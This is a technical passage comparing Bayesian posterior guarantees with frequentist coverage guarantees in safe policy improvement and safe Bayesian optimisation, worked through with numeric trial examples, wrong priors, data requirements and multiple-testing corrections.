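A little data may not change the result. Suppose somebody tries the action ten times and it leads to the catastrophe once. The posterior is Beta(2, 108), which still gives a 97.5% probability that the true rate is below 5%. The observed rate is 10%, but it comes from only ten trials, and the prior has the weight of 100 trials.

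Analysts sometimes weaken a Dirichlet prior by lowering its parameters. At 0.01 per state, the whole prior weighs as much as a single observation, so one catastrophe in ten tries would overwhelm it. But for an untried action, it still implies a 97% probability that the catastrophe's probability is below 5%. Any prior that treats the 100 states alike gives each an expected probability of 1%. Such a prior can assign at most a 20% probability to a catastrophe rate of 5% or more, by Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average. An analyst who wants a more cautious prior has to treat the catastrophic state differently from the others.

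### Experiments that count violations

Published experiments on Bayesian safe policy improvement seldom use a deliberately wrong prior. Petrik and Russell count a violation when the lower bound exceeds the policy's true return. In their single-transition experiment with a flat prior over five next states, RSVF had violations in about 5% of datasets at δ = 0.05, and the credible balls had none. However, they drew the true transition probabilities from the same prior that the algorithms used, so the 5% rate confirms RSVF's guarantee only when the prior is right.

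Two other experiments involve complete MDPs. One is RiverSwim, a standard problem in which a swimmer moves between six positions against a current. The prior is flat over all six, which describes the river poorly because the swimmer can't jump from one end to the other. None of the robust methods had any violations in 100 repetitions. The other experiment models a growing animal population, and its prior has the same exponential form as the simulated population. The robust methods had no violations there either.

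The RiverSwim result is mildly encouraging, but it isn't a hard test of a wrong prior because each dataset had the same number of samples from every state. Real logs cover some states poorly, and the prior matters most there. Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, attribute the absence of violations in their full MDP to three sources of caution: the method divides δ among many states and actions, approximates the ambiguity sets, and lets the worst case occur in every state at once. These leave a margin that can absorb a moderate error in the prior. RSVF had no such margin in the single-transition experiment, so a prior that was too optimistic would have pushed its violations above 5%. Tightening Bayesian bounds, which accounts for most of the progress in this area, also removes this accidental protection.

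*A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model* (2013) tests a wrong prior, a heavily weighted uniform one in an environment whose transitions aren't uniform. It measures average reward over 100,000 runs, not how often a guarantee is violated. Of the algorithms compared, the paper's own, POT, earned the most when the prior was reasonable and the least when it was wrong. VBRB, which is designed for a high-probability performance guarantee rather than the best average under the prior, showed the opposite pattern.

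The largest violation counts come from safe Bayesian optimisation, where an algorithm tunes a machine or a treatment by trying settings one at a time and must never try one whose true performance is below a threshold. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from settings known to be safe and fits a Gaussian process to the measurements. It adds a setting to the safe set when a lower bound on its performance, β posterior standard deviations below the posterior mean, is above the threshold.

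*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) points out that SafeOpt's guarantee is a coverage guarantee, although it uses a Bayesian model. For the guarantee to be valid, β, which scales the width of the confidence intervals, has to exceed the function's norm. The norm measures how large and jagged the function is relative to the scale and smoothness set by the kernel. Programmers find the theoretical values of β too conservative or too hard to calculate, so they set it to 2, 3 or 4.

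To measure the effect, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and 10,000 datasets for each. Averaged over the functions, a band with β = 2 failed to contain the whole function for 27% of datasets. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, close to the largest possible for that average, so the band must have failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others. A long-run rate averaged over functions would hide this difference. The measurements came only from the interval between 0 and 1, but they checked the band from −2 to 2. Over much of that range, the band had barely changed from the prior's, as with an untried action.

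They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one such function:

| How the algorithm set β | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Constant, β = 2 | 2,862 |
| Valid formula with the correct norm, δ = 0.01 | 0 |
| Same formula with a norm of 2.5 instead of 10, δ = 0.01 | 1,338 |

The β = 2 result shows the danger of using a posterior band on functions that didn't come from the prior. But even with the right prior, the band would be too narrow to contain a whole function reliably, because two standard deviations cover about 95% of the posterior at only one setting.

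The last row shows that a guarantee over repeated datasets can also fail because of a false assumption, even when no prior is at fault. The algorithm used the formula that comes with a proof, but it assumed too small a norm for the function, which narrowed the band by 7.5 standard deviations on each side. As a result, 13% of runs were unsafe instead of the promised 1%. This error is hard to avoid in practice, because nobody knows how to derive a bound on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge, and a very large guess can leave the algorithm unable to try anything new.

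Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm, LoSBO, whose safety doesn't depend on the Gaussian process. It assumes a limit L on how fast performance can change between settings and a limit E on the measurement error. If a setting at distance d from the last one satisfies

$$y - E - L\,d \;\ge\; h$$

where y is the last measurement and h the threshold, it is certainly safe. With y = 1, E = 0.1, L = 2 and h = 0.5, this covers every setting within a distance of 0.2. The Gaussian process only decides which of the safe settings to try next, so a wrong prior makes the search slower without making it more dangerous. Thomas and colleagues divide the work in the same way when they let any belief guide the search for a candidate and then test it without a prior.

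LoSBO is unsafe if L is too small, but an engineer can judge a maximum rate of change more easily than an abstract norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest getting it from physical knowledge or accurate simulations. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) keeps the norm but overestimates it from the data instead of asking the user for a bound, and gives a safety proof for the resulting algorithm.

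Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable when an algorithm has to be safe from the first step. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) write that safety is generally ill-posed without prior knowledge. Their method draws many possible environments from a Gaussian process and requires the policy to be safe in all of them. The guarantee holds only if the user knows a bound B on the norm of the difference between the initial model and the truth. For a one-dimensional state, the number of environments the proof requires grows roughly as exp(B²/2), so raising B from 2 to 4 multiplies it by about 400. Vignola and colleagues find that far fewer are enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover those smaller samples.

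### How Bayesians reply

Bayesians don't have to accept a prior as given, and the problem in the Beta(30, 10) example is partly due to a careless analyst. An analyst who is unsure about the prior should include that uncertainty in the model.

A hierarchical prior includes uncertainty about which prior is right. A simple version for the trial puts 90% probability on the Beta(30, 10) prior and 10% on the uniform one. After seven successes, the probability of the uniform component rises from 10% to 78%, because that result is about thirty times as likely under the uniform component as under the other. The posterior failure probability is then 71% instead of 3.4%, and the owner needs 11 successes to deploy. If the original prior was right, this stricter requirement rarely changes the decision, since only 3.6% of candidates score between 7 and 10.

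A candidate with θ = 0.45 still reaches 11 successes in 25% of trials, so the failure rate is five times δ even though the hierarchical prior has removed most of the damage.

The hierarchical priors that Behzadian and colleagues favour for MDPs link different states, and a similar prior can link actions. If the prior assumes that neighbouring doses have similar effects, data on the tried doses also change the belief about an untried one. This helps if their effects really are similar. But if the untried dose is the first to cross a toxic limit, data from the safe doses raise confidence in a dangerous one.

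Sensitivity analysis means repeating the calculation with other plausible priors. For a candidate with 12 successes, the choice matters a great deal:

| Prior | Posterior probability that θ < 0.5 after 12 successes |
|---|---|
| Beta(30, 10) | 0.08% |
| Beta(7, 3) | 6.8% |
| Uniform | 19.2% |
| Beta(3, 7) | 50% |

Only the most favourable prior permits deployment at δ = 0.05, so an owner can see from the table that the decision depends on the choice of prior. With 17 successes, all four priors permit deployment, and the owner doesn't need to settle which one is right. An analyst can make this check a formal rule by requiring the guarantee to hold for every prior in a set.

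A sensitivity analysis tests only the assumptions that differ among the priors it compares. For the untried action with 100 next states, Dirichlet priors with parameters from 0.5 to 1 all assume that a catastrophe is no more likely than any other outcome. An analyst who compares only these priors would find at least 97% confidence every time and might conclude that the result is robust, without having tested that assumption.

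Model checking compares the data with what the prior predicted. Under the Beta(30, 10) prior, the probability of 10 or fewer successes is 3.7%. An owner who distrusts the prior whenever the count falls in the lowest 5% of its predictions would reject the prior after 7 successes and return to the baseline or a weaker prior. In this example the check also raises the deployment threshold to 11, so it leaves the same 25% failure rate at θ = 0.45. The check relies on datasets that might have occurred but did not, which a posterior guarantee is supposed to make irrelevant. It also can't test beliefs about untried actions, since there are no data to compare them with.

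Behzadian and colleagues suggest using the frequentist version of their method when a good prior is hard to construct, but add that this version may need an excessive amount of data. An organisation with a small log and little reliable background knowledge may therefore be unable to justify replacing the baseline.

### When the data model is wrong

A coverage guarantee uses no prior, but like the posterior guarantee, it depends on a model of how the environment produced the log. If that model is false, neither guarantee can be relied on at its stated δ. More data reduce the effect of a wrong prior but don't fix a false model, because the estimates still converge to the wrong answer.

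Change over time is the simplest example. Suppose the candidate succeeds in 70% of episodes during the trial but only 45% after deployment, because conditions change, while the baseline stays at 50%. The exact test accepts the candidate in 42% of trials, and the posterior rule with a uniform prior accepts it in 61%. When either rule accepts the candidate, its conclusion is correct for the trial period, but the deployed policy is worse than the baseline.

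Hidden conditions can have the same effect without any trend. Suppose the candidate succeeds 80% of the time on half of all days and only 10% on the other half, for reasons nobody records. Its long-run success rate is 45%. If the owner runs all 20 episodes on a single day, they aren't independent, so the binomial formula is wrong. The owner would then deploy this inferior candidate in 40% of trials using the exact test, and in 46% using the posterior rule with a uniform prior. Running one episode on each of 20 days would make the episodes independent without requiring more of them.

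A condition missing from a log of past decisions may have influenced both the decisions and their outcomes. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are robust and half are frail, and the log doesn't show which. Doctors can tell, and they give a strong dose to the robust patients and a weak one to the frail. The strong dose helps 80% of robust patients but only 20% of frail ones, while the weak dose helps half of the frail. The log therefore shows success rates of 80% for the strong dose and 50% for the weak one. Judging by the log, giving everyone the strong dose would help 80% of patients, but it would help only 50%, fewer than the 65% helped by the doctors' current practice. The log violates Petrik and Russell's one assumption about the data, that each recorded next state follows the true transition probabilities for the recorded state and action.

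The recorded action probabilities of the old policy can also be wrong. Importance weighting divides by these probabilities, so if the old policy chose an action half the time but the log records a quarter, each use of that action counts double. A new policy that always takes this action and has a true return of 0.4 then appears to have a return of 0.8, and with enough data even a cautious lower bound will exceed a baseline of 0.5. Over ten such decisions in a row, the weight is 1,024 times too large.

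Methods that estimate the transition probabilities directly don't use the old policy's action probabilities to do so, so they avoid the error whether they build their sets from Hoeffding's inequality or from a posterior. The error can still affect them if the misrecorded policy is also the baseline. SPIBB would then copy the wrong probabilities in the states where it has too little data to depart from the baseline.

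## Data requirements, and choosing a policy with the data that test it

A guarantee without a prior can require more data than an organisation will ever collect. Laroche and colleagues give a formula for the threshold N∧, the number of visits a state-action pair needs before SPIBB may depart from the baseline there. It is the Hoeffding radius solved for the number of observations. With S states, A actions and a largest allowed error ε in the estimated transition probabilities,

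$$N_\wedge = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{S A\,2^{S}}{\delta}$$

For a gridworld with 25 squares and four actions, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 24.93 and the threshold is 4,986 visits. For all 100 state-action pairs to reach it, the dataset must contain about half a million transitions, even if the visits are spread equally.

Most of this requirement comes from the number of states. The factor 2²⁵ contributes 17.3 to the logarithm, the 100 pairs 4.6, and δ 3.0. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.005 adds about 460 visits per pair, or 9%, and each extra state adds about 140.

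Greater precision also requires much more data, because halving ε quadruples the threshold. At γ = 0.95, SPIBB's theorem gives an informative bound only when ε is below 0.025, and at ε = 0.025 the threshold is about 80,000 visits per state-action pair.

Laroche and colleagues used a gridworld of exactly this size. They collected 12 million trajectories and found that some pairs occurred in every trajectory, some once in several million, and some never. They tested thresholds from 5 to 1,000 and got their best results with 5, although they note that "the theory would advise to use higher values". With five visits, the Hoeffding radius is 3.2. Two probability distributions can't differ by more than 2, so a ball of that radius contains every distribution and the theorem guarantees nothing. Even so, the worst 1% of runs ended only about ten points below the baseline, in a task where reaching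 the goal earns 100 points, and part of that gap was evaluation noise.

The problem also appears in very small models. In Petrik and Russell's example with three states, one action and ten observations, the Hoeffding radius at δ = 0.1 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{10}\,\ln\frac{3 \cdot 1 \cdot 2^3}{0.1}} \approx 1.05$$

This is more than half the largest possible distance. At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality needs 26 observations to match the radius of 0.7 that the credible ball achieves with ten. The prior was flat and contained very little information, so it explains little of the difference.

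### What the prior contributes

We can use the trial to separate the effects. Suppose the owner can choose the number of episodes and wants a candidate with θ = 0.7 to pass at least 80% of the time. For each rule at δ = 0.05, the table gives the smallest trial that achieves this and how often a candidate with θ = 0.5 would pass it.

| Rule | Episodes | Successes required | Pass rate at θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
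| Hoeffding's bound | 64 | 42 | 0.8% |
| Exact test | 37 | 24 | 4.9% |
| Posterior, uniform prior | 34 | 22 | 6.1% |
| Posterior, Beta(7, 3) prior | 19 | 12 | 18.0% |

Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the exact binomial calculation gives the largest reduction in the data required, 27 episodes. Both rules guarantee coverage, so the owner gives up only unneeded caution. Moving from the exact test to a uniform prior reduces the requirement by only three more episodes.

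The Beta(7, 3) prior, which suits a team with a good record, uses outside knowledge to save another 15 episodes, but the owner also accepts a different guarantee. A candidate just below the baseline now passes in almost 18% of trials, more than three times the limit a coverage guarantee would set. The posterior guarantee holds if the team's candidates follow the prior, in which case only 9% are worse than the baseline. If they don't, the trial may now be too short to show that the prior is wrong.

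### Guaranteed returns on five standard problems

Behzadian and colleagues compare the two kinds of guarantee on complete MDPs. They measure how far the return that a method can guarantee, ρ̂, falls below ρ̄, the best return under the mean transition probabilities:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\bar\rho - \hat\rho}{|\bar\rho|}$$

A lower loss is better, and the loss can exceed 1 when the guaranteed return is negative. The table shows their results at δ = 0.05 for ordinary balls and for balls whose shape they adjusted to the values of the next states.

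| Problem | Posterior, ordinary | Posterior, reshaped | Coverage, ordinary | Coverage, reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Population growth | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart-Pole | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

With reshaped sets, the posterior method guarantees 75% of the reference return in RiverSwim and the coverage method guarantees 47%. In Cart-Pole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, they guarantee 88% and 23%, respectively.

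These numbers reflect different guarantees. In Cart-Pole, the posterior method's 88% depends on this dataset and this prior, while the coverage method's 23% comes from a procedure that overstates the policy's return in at most 5% of datasets, whatever the true transition probabilities. Someone who needs that limit on the error rate can't get it by switching to the posterior method.

The table also doesn't show whether either promise held, because Behzadian and colleagues used a fixed dataset for each problem and compared the guaranteed returns, not how often the true return fell short of the guarantee. The loss doesn't measure how badly the policies perform either, since a cautious method can find a good policy but guarantee only a small part of its return.

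The prior alone does not explain the difference in Cart-Pole. With ordinary balls, the posterior and coverage methods have almost the same loss, 0.77 and 0.78, and a large gap appears only after the balls are reshaped. One likely reason is that the model has 200 states. The resulting factor of 2²⁰⁰ in the ordinary Hoeffding radius means that a state-action pair needs about 70 visits before the ball excludes any distribution. Reshaping such a loose set may achieve little. Posterior samples, in contrast, show directly how much a reshaped ball can shrink.

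Behzadian and colleagues report that reshaping reduces the loss by a factor of 2.8 on average in the posterior setting and "reliably" by 1.6 in the coverage setting. The 1.6 average is largely due to one problem, machine replacement, where the loss fell from 5.83 to 1.05. The average over the other four problems is only 1.13.

In RiverSwim, some of the saving probably comes from knowing which moves are possible, which has little to do with degrees of belief. The prior is flat over the positions the swimmer can reach in one step, so it excludes impossible jumps. When Petrik and Russell used a flat prior over all six positions, their credible balls were only slightly better than Hoeffding's. A coverage method can use the same knowledge. If each move has at most three possible outcomes, the factor 2⁶ in the Hoeffding radius becomes 2³, and the required number of visits falls by 22%.

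### Tighter coverage bounds from structure

Recent research has reduced the data requirements of coverage guarantees considerably without adding a prior. Engelen and colleagues give a bound on SPIBB's threshold that has no factor of 2^S. In terms of ε, it is

$$N_\wedge \le \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{8 S^2 A^2}{\delta}$$

The stated formula for the bound has the allowance ζ in the denominator where it should have ζ². The bound is a number of visits, which can't depend on whether rewards are in dollars or cents, and only the formula with ζ² gives the same number in both units.

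Earlier research obtained the improvement by rewriting each transition as a series of choices between two next states. Each choice is then a yes-or-no experiment, like an episode of the trial, and the analysis no longer has to cover every possible group of next states.

Petrik and Russell derive another small set for problems where the user knows how the states rank in value. The worst case then moves probability from better states to worse ones, so only groups such as "the best three states" matter, and at most S of these replace the 2^S. They also use this set in experiments where they haven't established the ranking, to explore how much of the caution comes from the inequality. The coverage guarantee doesn't apply there.

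The table compares the visits per pair for four actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

| Bound | 25 states | 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Original SPIBB threshold | 4,986 | 140,888 |
| Bound without 2^S | 2,858 | 4,333 |
| Known ranking of states | 2,164 | 3,640 |

With 1,000 states, the second bound is more than 30 times smaller than the first for the same guarantee in the same environments, so the first was large mostly because its derivation was loose.

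Engelen and colleagues also cite a bound on ζ that requires less data than the one in the second row. It uses the Beta distribution in place of Hoeffding's inequality, much as the exact test replaced Hoeffding's bound in the trial, and reduces the requirement for the 25-state example to about 2,100 visits.

Their own method, which pools observations of transitions that share the same probabilities, can reduce the data requirement much further. In Laroche and colleagues' gridworld, every move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, backwards 5%, and to each side 10%, except where a wall is in the way. Nine squares don't touch a wall, and each has four actions, so 36 state-action pairs share the same probabilities. With pooling, the original threshold of 4,986 visits applies to the whole group, or about 140 visits per pair on average.

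Engelen and colleagues also remove actions that can't be worth taking. They calculate each action's best and worst possible returns by assuming that the most or least favorable of the possible next states always occurs. If one action's best return is lower than another's worst, the first action is worse whatever the transition probabilities are. This comparison requires no data, and it stops SPIBB from copying such actions from the baseline. Across their techniques, they report improvements in data efficiency of several orders of magnitude.

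A Bayesian could express the same structure through a prior, so the advantage isn't exclusive to coverage methods. But the advantage does change the comparison with informative priors, because an engineer who knows that every wheel of a robot slips in the same way can use that fact without an opinion about how often the wheels slip.

### Testing many candidates

So far, the owner has had one candidate. Suppose the team offers ten, each with a true success rate of 0.5, and the owner gives each its own 20-episode trial. The exact test accepts any one of them in 2.1% of trials. If the trials are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

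$$1 - (1 - 0.0207)^{10} \approx 0.19$$

Candidates slightly worse than the baseline would pass at nearly the same rate. An owner who deploys the best of the ten would therefore end up with a policy worse than the baseline in almost 19% of datasets, even though each test stays within the 5% limit. With 100 such candidates, the figure would be 88%.

Logged data create the same problem, because an algorithm can use one log to evaluate any number of policies. Thomas and colleagues point out that testing two policies on the same data can raise the error rate to 2δ. The tests may be strongly correlated, which usually makes the increase smaller, but an analyst can't count on this.

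The simplest correction is the union bound, which divides δ by the number of tests. With ten candidates, each test's error rate can be at most 0.5%, so the owner must require 17 successes instead of 15. The probability of accepting any bad candidate is then at most 1.3%. However, a candidate with θ = 0.7 passes only 11% of the time, down from 42%.

With this correction, the required data grows slowly with the number of policies, because that number appears inside a logarithm. The 25-square gridworld has 4²⁵, or about a quadrillion, policies that choose a single action in each square. Dividing δ by this number in Hoeffding's inequality multiplies the required data by about 13. Hoeffding balls don't need this correction, because their lower bounds already hold for every policy at once.

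Thomas and colleagues' separate test needs no correction either, because it involves only one policy. They choose the candidate using one fifth of the trajectories and test it on the remaining four fifths.

Suppose an owner has 200 episodes and ten candidates, one with θ = 0.7 and the other nine just below 0.5. If the owner tests each candidate on 20 episodes and uses the union bound, the good one passes 11% of the time. The owner could instead run each candidate for four episodes, choose the one with the most successes, and use the remaining 160 episodes to test it. With so few episodes to choose from, the owner picks the good candidate only 27% of the time, with ties broken at random. But once chosen, it almost always passes, so this plan finds it more than twice as often as testing all ten.

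The division into one fifth and four fifths isn't best for every problem. In this example, the search is the weak part, so the owner would do better to use more episodes for it. With a log, however, every trajectory can help evaluate every candidate, so the owner doesn't have to divide the search data among them.

A small training set can still lead to overfitting. Thomas and colleagues found that, when data are scarce, their search tends to choose policies that look exceptional in training and then fail the test. They reduce this by considering only mixtures of a new policy and the initial one:

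$$\mu_\alpha(a \mid s) = \alpha\,\pi(a \mid s) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_0(a \mid s)$$

A small α keeps the candidate close to the initial policy π₀. The algorithm selects α by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the training set and checks the result on another.

### Reusing data to shape an ambiguity set

An analyst can also overfit when choosing the ambiguity set. Behzadian and colleagues' coverage theorems require that the weights, which determine the shape of each ball, don't depend on the data used to set its size. An analyst who tries many shapes and keeps the one with the best guaranteed return is choosing among many tests, as the owner did with ten candidates. Behzadian and colleagues therefore recommend using a separate dataset to choose the weights.

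Their next sentence is probably missing the word "not". They write that reusing the same dataset "empirically does compromise the percentile guarantees", which would support the recommendation, but the sentence begins with "However", as if introducing an exception. They probably meant that reuse did no harm in their experiments. The conference version and the preprint have the same wording.

Under either reading, the theorems don't cover choosing and testing a policy with the same data. The published losses can't show whether this reuse did harm, because they don't count violations. If the intended claim is that it did no harm, the likely explanation is that Hoeffding's inequality gives conservative bounds, which could offset some overfitting. A tighter inequality would leave less margin for overfitting.

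The same theorems appear to contain another misprint. They require δ to be at most a sum that bounds from above the probability that the ball misses the truth, but the proof in the appendix requires δ to be at least that sum. A ball of radius zero would satisfy the condition as printed.

In the posterior version, the analyst can use the whole dataset to choose the ball's shape and size. Given the data, each ball has a fixed posterior probability, and trying other balls first doesn't change it. The only risk is overfitting to a finite set of posterior samples, because a ball tailored to 1,000 draws may contain a smaller share of the full posterior. The analyst can check this with fresh posterior draws, which take computing time but no new data.

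### Selection under a posterior

A posterior also needs no correction when the owner chooses among candidates, provided the prior is right. Suppose the ten success rates have independent priors and candidate j has the most successes. The probability of this result, given θ_j, is

$$P(k_j,\ j \text{ is best} \mid \theta_j) = P(k_j \mid \theta_j)\; P(\text{no other candidate exceeds } k_j)$$

The second factor depends on the other candidates but not on θ_j, so it cancels when Bayes' rule normalizes the posterior. Under a uniform prior, a candidate with 14 successes has a 3.9% probability of being worse than the baseline, whether it was the only candidate or the best of ten.

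The argument also applies to an algorithm that searches all policies in an MDP, because P(F | D) concerns only the policy that the algorithm returns. In a coverage analysis the data vary, so the chosen policy varies too, and the search tends to choose policies whose estimated returns are too high by chance.

If the candidates' success rates really are spread evenly from 0 to 1, choosing the best of ten makes deployment safer. The owner deploys a policy in 98% of cases, and about 0.1% of the deployed policies are worse than the baseline, compared with 0.8% with only one candidate. The best of ten usually has far more than 14 successes.

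If all ten candidates instead have success rates just below 0.5, at least one reaches 14 successes in about 45% of datasets. The owner then deploys a worse policy and reports a failure probability of 3.9% or less. With a single candidate, this would happen in about 6% of datasets, so choosing among ten makes the same wrong prior much more harmful.

Independent uniform priors are a risky choice here because they express strong beliefs about the candidates as a group, even though each prior looks neutral on its own. A uniform prior for one candidate gives it an even chance of beating the baseline. Ten independent uniform priors imply only a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten candidates are worse. For 100 candidates, they imply a 99.997% probability that at least one succeeds more than 90% of the time. Few teams would claim this about 100 minor variations of the same policy. Uniform priors on transition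 probabilities have a similar problem when a model has many possible next states.

A hierarchical prior can correct this by using the data from all the candidates to estimate how much their success rates differ. Suppose the ten counts are 7, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 14. With independent uniform priors, the owner deploys the last candidate at a reported risk of 3.9%. But counts this similar would be surprising if the true success rates were spread from 0 to 1.

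Suppose the owner had considered it equally likely that the group's success rates follow a uniform distribution or a Beta(50, 50) distribution, which clusters around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The ten counts are roughly 10,000 times as probable under the second. The posterior for the best candidate is then approximately Beta(64, 56), and the probability that this candidate is worse than the baseline rises to 23%, so the owner keeps the baseline.

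This correction requires the records of the losing candidates. If the team reports only the winner's 14 successes, the owner can't see how closely the candidates were clustered. A fresh trial of the winner would again keep the exact test's error rate within its 5% limit, however many candidates the team had tried before.

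## Bayesian methods required to meet an error rate over datasets

An organisation could use a posterior to make the decision, but only if the method's error rate over datasets is also acceptable. Statisticians call this general position calibrated Bayes. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, argued that a Bayesian's tool-kit should include frequency calculations. Little (2006), in *Calibrated Bayes*, would use Bayesian methods for inference under an assumed model and frequentist methods for assessing the model, because he considers each strong where the other is weak.

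Little's proposal is weaker than a coverage guarantee, because his frequency calculations test whether the model fits the data but don't limit how often the method fails. He describes two such checks. George Box's compares the data with the prior's predictions, while Rubin's compares them with new datasets simulated from the posterior. Suppose the trial's owner has the overoptimistic Beta(30, 10) prior and sees seven successes. The probability of a count this low is 0.2% under Box's check and 2.9% under Rubin's. Rubin's check is less strict because the posterior has already adjusted to the seven successes, which is why critics say the check uses the data twice. Nine successes, a typical result for a candidate with θ = 0.45, give a probability of 8% under Rubin's check, so an owner who questions the prior only when the probability is below 5% would keep it and deploy this inferior candidate.

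Berger (2022), in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*, prefers to test a method's track record by checking whether its average reported accuracy matches its average actual accuracy across many different real problems. Berger calls this the gold standard of frequentist evaluation. If a company has deployed 200 updates with an average reported risk of 2%, about four should turn out worse than their baselines. If the reported risks were accurate, there would be eight or more such failures only about 5% of the time. But the company learns that the reports were wrong only after deploying the bad policies, and a method with a good average can still fail often in one kind of environment.

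The stricter demand is that P(F | M) must also be at most δ in every environment.

### Calculating the error rate and raising the threshold

In the trial, the posterior rule with a uniform prior requires 14 successes and accepts a candidate with θ = 0.5 in 5.8% of datasets. Candidates just below the baseline pass almost as often, so the rule's error rate exceeds the 5% limit. Raising the threshold to 15, as in the exact test, lowers the rate to 2.1% and satisfies both guarantees.

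Safe policy improvement always allows this kind of repair, because keeping the baseline is never a failure. If the owner adds a second condition for deployment, neither P(F | M) nor P(F | D) can rise. In the trial, the stricter of the two thresholds then decides:

| Prior | Successes required by the posterior | Successes required by both guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(30, 10) | 7 | 15 |
| Beta(7, 3) | 13 | 15 |
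| Uniform | 14 | 15 |
| Beta(3, 7) | 17 | 17 |
| 95% at θ = 0.49, 5% at θ = 0.7 | 19 | 19 |

A favourable prior therefore gains nothing here, however good the evidence for it, while an unfavourable one still raises the requirement.

The calculation must also match how the owner collects the data. Little says that calibrated Bayes has no penalty for looking at the results early, but that doing so makes the inference more sensitive to the prior. A coverage requirement does impose a penalty. If the owner computes the posterior after every episode and deploys as soon as the uniform-prior rule allows, they will deploy a candidate with θ = 0.5 in 16.5% of trials of up to 20 episodes. The owner would have to choose the stopping plan in advance and set stricter thresholds for it.

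In the trial, one calculation at θ = 0.5 covers every bad candidate, because better candidates always pass more often. An MDP usually has no obvious worst environment. A gridworld with 25 squares and four actions has 100 lists of transition probabilities, and trying every combination of just two versions of each would mean simulating 2¹⁰⁰ environments, so analysts can only simulate a selection. *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* recommends evaluating Bayesian procedures in realistic situations that are more general than those assumed in deriving them. Such tests can expose a bad method, but they can't prove that the error rate stays below δ in the environments nobody simulated.

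### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

With enough data, the two guarantees may agree without any adjustment. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem applies to smooth models with a fixed number of parameters. The true value θ* must lie inside the range of possible values, not on its edge, and the prior density must be continuous and positive there. As the number of observations n grows, the posterior then approaches a normal distribution:

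$$p(\theta \mid D) \;\approx\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(\hat\theta_n,\ \frac{1}{n}\, I(\theta^*)^{-1}\right)$$

Here θ̂ₙ is the value that makes the data most likely, and I(θ*) is the Fisher information, which measures how much one observation reveals about θ. Over repeated datasets, θ̂ₙ varies around θ* with the same variance. A 95% credible interval is therefore approximately a 95% confidence interval, whatever the prior was.

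How much data this takes depends on the prior. The table applies the posterior rule at δ = 0.05 with the Beta(30, 10) prior:

| Episodes | Successes required | Pass rate at θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 94% |
| 200 | 103 | 36% |
| 2,000 | 1,028 | 11% |
| 20,000 | 10,107 | 6.6% |

The prior's 30 successes in 40 episodes are ten more than an average candidate with θ = 0.5 would achieve. Chance variation in the count grows with the square root of n, so these ten extra successes matter less as n increases. But the error rate is still above 5% after 20,000 episodes.

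Lobo and colleagues rely on the theorem for their large-sample results. They assume that, as the log grows, every state and action appears infinitely often and the prior becomes negligible. These assumptions are reasonable for comparing the sizes of ambiguity sets, which is their purpose. An organisation that wanted an error rate from the theorem would have to check whether its own log comes close to meeting them.

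For transition probabilities, the relevant n is the number of visits to a state-action pair, not the length of the log. If the baseline takes an action once per thousand visits to a state, 20,000 visits yield about 20 observations of that action, so a strong prior on its outcome behaves as in the first row of the table rather than the last.

The theorem also doesn't cover transition probabilities of exactly zero, which are common in MDPs because most states can't be reached in one step from most others. Bochkina and Green (2014) show in *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models* that the posterior still concentrates on the true value in this case, and faster than usual, but its limiting shape has Gamma components that depend on how the prior behaves near the boundary.

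Suppose an action has caused no catastrophe in n tries. With a Beta(1, 1) prior on the catastrophe's probability, the 95% upper posterior limit is about 3/n. With a Beta(0.01, 1) prior, it is about 0.0034/n, which is almost 900 times smaller, and this ratio doesn't shrink as n grows. Now suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and the log contains 1,000 tries. About 37% of such logs contain no catastrophe, and for those the second prior gives an upper limit of about 3 in a million, far below the true rate. A longer log would correct this error, but the same problem would remain for rarer catastrophes.

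### When the posterior is normal but the error rate is still wrong

Even a normal posterior doesn't guarantee the right error rate. *Frequentist size of Bayesian inequality tests* (Kaplan and Zhuo, 2016) examines rules that reject a hypothesis when its posterior probability is at most α. It assumes samples large enough that the posterior matches the variation over datasets. Here the hypothesis would be that the new policy is worse than the baseline. If the environments where this is true fill one side of a flat boundary, the worst error rate is exactly α. This result suits the comparison of one fixed policy with the baseline, because a smooth boundary is nearly flat at the scale of large-sample errors. If those environments fill only part of one side, the worst error rate is at least α and can be well above it.

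Suppose a company sells the same update to two hospitals and counts it as a failure only if both end up worse off. Each hospital has its own data and a flat prior. Two posterior probabilities of 22% multiply to less than 5%, so the company deploys the update, although the evidence at each hospital is weak. If the update is really no different from the baseline at either hospital, each posterior probability is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 over repeated datasets. Their product is then at most 0.05 with probability

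$$0.05\,(1 + \ln 20) \approx 0.20$$

The company deploys in 20% of datasets, and almost as often if the update is slightly worse at both hospitals and the difference is too small to detect from the data.

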